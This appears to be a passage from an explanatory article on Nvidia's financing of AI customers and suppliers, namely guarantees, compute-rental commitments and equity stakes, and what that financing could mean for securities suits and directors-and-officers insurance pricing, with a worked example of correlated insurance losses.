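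Nvidia does all of these things, as its report for the quarter ending July 26, 2026 and its later results make clear.

| Form of support | Amount in 2026 | What Nvidia could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion held in July | The value of the shares |
| Promises to rent computing from AI cloud companies | $36 billion in July, $32 billion in October | Rent for capacity that nobody else wants |
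| Guarantees of partners' obligations | $108.5 billion including an August deal, $118 billion in October | Payments if the partners default |

Almost all the guarantees relate to a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support leases there between SB Energy, the landlord, and an affiliate of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. If the affiliate defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must cover defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to $105 billion in total. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The deal gives Nvidia a large customer that cannot easily switch to another chipmaker, and it gives OpenAI a site it might not have been able to secure on its own credit.

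Nvidia is unlikely to reach the $105 billion ceiling. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins, and Nvidia does not expect the first of nine construction phases to be finished before early 2028. The amount at risk then falls over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantees also end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that the company had not yet paid anything under its guarantees. The full $118 billion is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

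Nvidia's promises to rent computing capacity from AI cloud companies that buy its equipment usually last six years. The cloud company can take the capacity back if another customer offers a better rate, so Nvidia acts as a customer of last resort. The promise costs Nvidia little while computing is scarce, but a great deal if demand collapses. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'*, an article for the Korean site iNews24, that these commitments take effect only once the cloud company has financed its equipment and started running the data centre. Some can be reduced or cancelled.

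Nvidia supports CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips, in several ways at once. It invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, according to the same Korean report, and has also given it guarantees and agreed to buy computing from it.

It is hard to say how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on its own money. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Its revenue in those nine months was about $294 billion. If every dollar it invested had come back in chip orders, those orders would have made up about 20% of sales. The true share could be lower, because companies also spend investors' money on staff, buildings and power, or higher if they borrowed against Nvidia's investment and spent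 the loans on chips.

Nvidia's financial support for AI cloud companies and model makers has an innocent explanation. Nvidia says these customers have plenty of demand but can't yet borrow on good terms, and that it expects its largest cloud customers to arrange their own sites. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and Nvidia can afford to. But if so, Nvidia is giving most of its support to the customers lenders trust least. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" because a downturn would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

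Nvidia has committed even more to its own suppliers. These commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to the Korean report. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these component orders, but it would have to pay for the rest even if its customers stopped buying.

### From a financing deal to a lawsuit

To sue successfully over a company's financing of its customers, investors would need a statement that the financing had made misleading, because financing a customer is not in itself securities fraud, even if the company loses money on it. Suppose a chip company tells analysts that demand far exceeds supply, without mentioning that it has guaranteed the debts of the customers who placed a third of its orders. One of those customers fails, its orders disappear and the chip company's shares fall by 25%. Investors could argue that the remark about demand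 was a half-truth because it omitted the guarantees, and that the customer's failure revealed the omission.

This would resemble Nvidia's cryptocurrency case, in which investors also claimed that the company hid who was buying its chips, leading them to mistake a temporary boom for lasting demand.

Investors have brought such claims before. By 2000, Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had promised to lend its customers about $8 billion. When the telecoms boom ended, many of those customers could not pay. Investors accused Lucent of overstating its revenue and prospects, and it settled in 2003 for cash and securities worth more than $500 million. The suit was about more than the loans, but the loans helped make Lucent's loss from falling demand much bigger.

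Nvidia would have a good defence because it has disclosed a lot. Its July report gives the amount of each kind of support, explains what would trigger the Ohio guarantees, and warns that the results depend on how customers and partners perform. Federal law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings of this kind. A plaintiff would do better to look for a spoken remark that was more optimistic than the filings, or for evidence that Nvidia knew a particular partner was about to default.

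Investors could also challenge how Nvidia values its investments. Its gains on shares in other companies came to $23.7 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. In the following quarter the gains fell to $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on holdings without a public market price. Deciding when a private company has lost value takes judgment, and investors might allege that Nvidia recognised a loss too late, though no one has publicly shown that it did.

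Smaller AI companies may be more likely to face such suits, since they have less cash and some disclose less. Hattauer, an underwriter at Zurich quoted in Insurance Business' *If the AI 'bubble' deflates, could boards be on the hook?*, says the insurer increasingly sees companies fund data centres through separate legal entities that keep the debt off their own balance sheets. Hattauer does not think such structures are always improper, but said underwriters view them with suspicion and ask companies why they chose one. The D&O Diary cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that nine large technology companies have $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet AI obligations.

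Investors sued Microsoft in June 2026, the website builder Wix in July and the cloud company Rackspace in August, alleging that each had disclosed too little about how fast its AI spending was growing. The suits suggest that plaintiffs' lawyers are reading AI companies' spending plans closely, though none of the suits depends on circular financing.

### One shock and several policies

Insurers normally rely on their customers making claims at different times. A scandal at a drug company doesn't make a scandal at an airline more likely, so premiums from one can help pay claims from the other. This works less well if the insured companies have lent to each other, guaranteed each other's debts and bought each other's shares.

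Suppose an insurer covers four companies. The limits are invented.

| Company | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Chipmaker | $25 million |
| Cloud company | $15 million |
| AI developer | $10 million |
| Data centre landlord | $10 million |
| Total | $60 million |

Suppose an AI developer announces that it can't pay its rent, and its landlord demands the money from the chipmaker that guaranteed it. A cloud company that rents most of its chips to the developer warns that it may breach its loan terms. The chipmaker cuts its sales forecast and writes down its shares in the developer and the cloud company. Investors in each of the four companies sue, saying its managers knew about the danger and kept quiet. Each company has its own policy, so an insurer that covers all four may have to pay out on every one.

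If each policy has a 5% chance of a full loss in any year, the insurer's average cost is $3 million a year whether or not the companies are connected. However, connections between the companies change the chance of a disastrous year.

| | Unconnected companies | One shock always hits all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost per year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Chance of at least one full loss in a year | 18.5% | 5% |
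| Chance of losing the whole $60 million in a year | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |

Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes, but an underwriter who priced each of the four policies correctly on its own could still badly underestimate the risk of holding them all. This is a good reason to follow Canning's advice about financial ties. If a broker can list a client's main lenders, customers and guarantors, the underwriter can check for overlaps with other policies. An insurer that finds too many overlaps can offer smaller limits or pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

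If the chipmaker in the example had bought only Side A coverage, as Nvidia reportedly has, the insurer would pay nothing for the class action against the company itself. The worst year would cost the insurer $35 million, unless the chipmaker's directors also had to settle a derivative suit. By not insuring its own liability, Nvidia therefore spares its insurers some of the losses that trouble at its customers would cause.

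Before the Nvidia scandal, *AI litigation and its impact on D&O insurance* (Schwartzman and Herm, 2025), an article for the actuarial firm Milliman, had discussed features of AI that make losses across the whole D&O market more likely. The D&O Diary had also warned in September 2026 that in a chain of circular deals "a mishap anywhere in the sequence could have cascading economic effects". A sudden change in US export controls, which LaCroix considers the larger danger at Nvidia, could also hurt several chip companies at once, even if they have never done business together.

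The example is still hypothetical, as no chain of defaults has led to a set of D&O claims against connected AI companies. Some of the most important companies in the chain are still private, which limits the number of investors who could sue, but that will change as they list their shares. Anthropic, an AI developer in which Nvidia has invested, is planning an initial public offering. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material error in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Snape (2026), in *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits*, reported in October that an executive at the brokerage Relation wants brokers to help companies assess their cover well before an offering.

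### A buyer's market

Companies were able to buy D&O insurance cheaply when the scandal broke. Prices move in cycles. Insurers charge more after heavy losses, high prices attract new competitors, and competition pushes prices down again. Prices last rose sharply between 2019 and 2021, according to The D&O Diary, and began to fall in 2022. West (2025), in *Easy Street*, cited a report by the broker Aon of more than $1 billion in surplus D&O capacity, meaning cover that insurers were ready to sell but had no buyers for.

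By September 2026 prices had largely stopped falling. The D&O Diary expected them to stay roughly flat, since insurers still had ample capacity and most of the big ones were profitable. In April PropertyCasualty360 had forecast cuts of up to 5% on the first layer of cover for listed companies with strong records, and flat or slightly higher prices for riskier ones.

Investors filed 207 securities class actions in 2025, down from 226 in 2024. The average settlement also fell slightly, to about $40 million, but the median rose 21% to $17 million, the highest in ten years. An insurer could reasonably conclude that suits were becoming less common but typically more expensive.

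Few insurers have tried to exclude AI from their policies. Fine, a specialist interviewed for Insurance Business' *AI oversight creates fresh governance pressure for directors and officers*, said one insurer had considered a broad AI exclusion for private companies but dropped the idea. Listed companies buy D&O cover largely for securities suits, so their brokers would insist on keeping those covered. An AI exclusion would make a policy almost useless to a company like Nvidia, whose whole business is AI, and in a buyer's market the company could go to another insurer. According to The D&O Diary, such exclusions could spread if the buyer's market ended.

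### Costs that take years to appear

Nelson Kefauver of Intact Specialty, another insurer, said on December 3 that brokers face tougher questions about governance while insurers assess litigation costs that could take years to emerge (Snape, 2026, *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?*). An insurer must set its price at the start of a policy, but a suit that investors file during the policy year may not settle until long afterwards.

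Nvidia's cryptocurrency litigation shows how hard the cost is to predict. In July 2026, more than seven years after investors filed the class action, Nvidia reported that it had set aside nothing for the case and could not reasonably estimate what it might lose. Two months later, it accepted the $290 million settlement. Shareholders filed the first derivative suit over the same events in January 2019. The July report listed that case and several like it as still on hold, so anyone who insured Nvidia's directors in 2018 still does not know the full cost.

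The delay is also a reason to be careful with insurers' reported profits, which The D&O Diary treats as a sign that prices are unlikely to jump. An insurer's profit for 2026 depends on its own estimate of claims it may not finish paying until the 2030s. If AI suits cost more than insurers assumed, today's prices will have been too low, and insurers will have sold several years of policies before they find out. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, was among those worried in 2025 that cheap cover would leave insurers unprepared for future claims, according to West.

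That worry may prove wrong if judges dismiss many of the AI suits and insurers have allowed enough for the rest. The uncertainty Kefauver describes also makes it hard to show that current prices are too low.

### Whether the Nvidia affair has changed anything

By early December, nobody had published evidence that the affair had changed the price or terms of D&O insurance. This was unsurprising. Because most policies last a year, few companies had renewed since Huang resigned, and the most recent detailed survey of the market, by The D&O Diary, dates from September. Canning and Kefauver both described closer scrutiny, but an underwriter can ask more questions without raising the price, particularly when competitors are ready to take the business.

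A large payout could have more effect. US securities class actions settled for about $3 billion in total in 2025, so a loss that used up Nvidia's reported $950 million of coverage would equal roughly a third of that. Several insurers would share the loss, but each would probably review what it charges other big technology companies. Only an extraordinarily large derivative settlement would produce such a loss.

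Even if prices rise in 2027, it will be difficult to know whether the Nvidia scandal caused the increase. Before the scandal, the decline in prices had already levelled off, and a Carrier Management headline reported that AM Best expected the market to tighten. The scandal would be a more plausible cause if insurers raised prices for AI companies with dominant founders while charging everyone else about the same.

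Nvidia's own insurance renewal should provide an earlier test, if the terms become public. The insurers will know about the hearings, the admitted control weaknesses and the pending suits, so they will probably try to exclude new claims connected with Megaspeed or Huang's relationships. They may also charge a higher premium or offer lower limits. An independent chief compliance officer would help Nvidia argue for better terms.

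Insurers have a commercial reason to stress the danger. They would like to charge more after several years of falling prices, and brokers would like to sell more cover. Interviews with the trade press also serve as advertising. LaCroix, who writes much of The D&O Diary, works for an insurance intermediary. They may still be right about founders and circular financing, and an insurer that exaggerated the risk would lose customers to one that did not. But they can issue warnings without giving up any business. If underwriters turned down business, or cut the limit they offered to a profitable AI company, that would be much better evidence that they believe the warnings.
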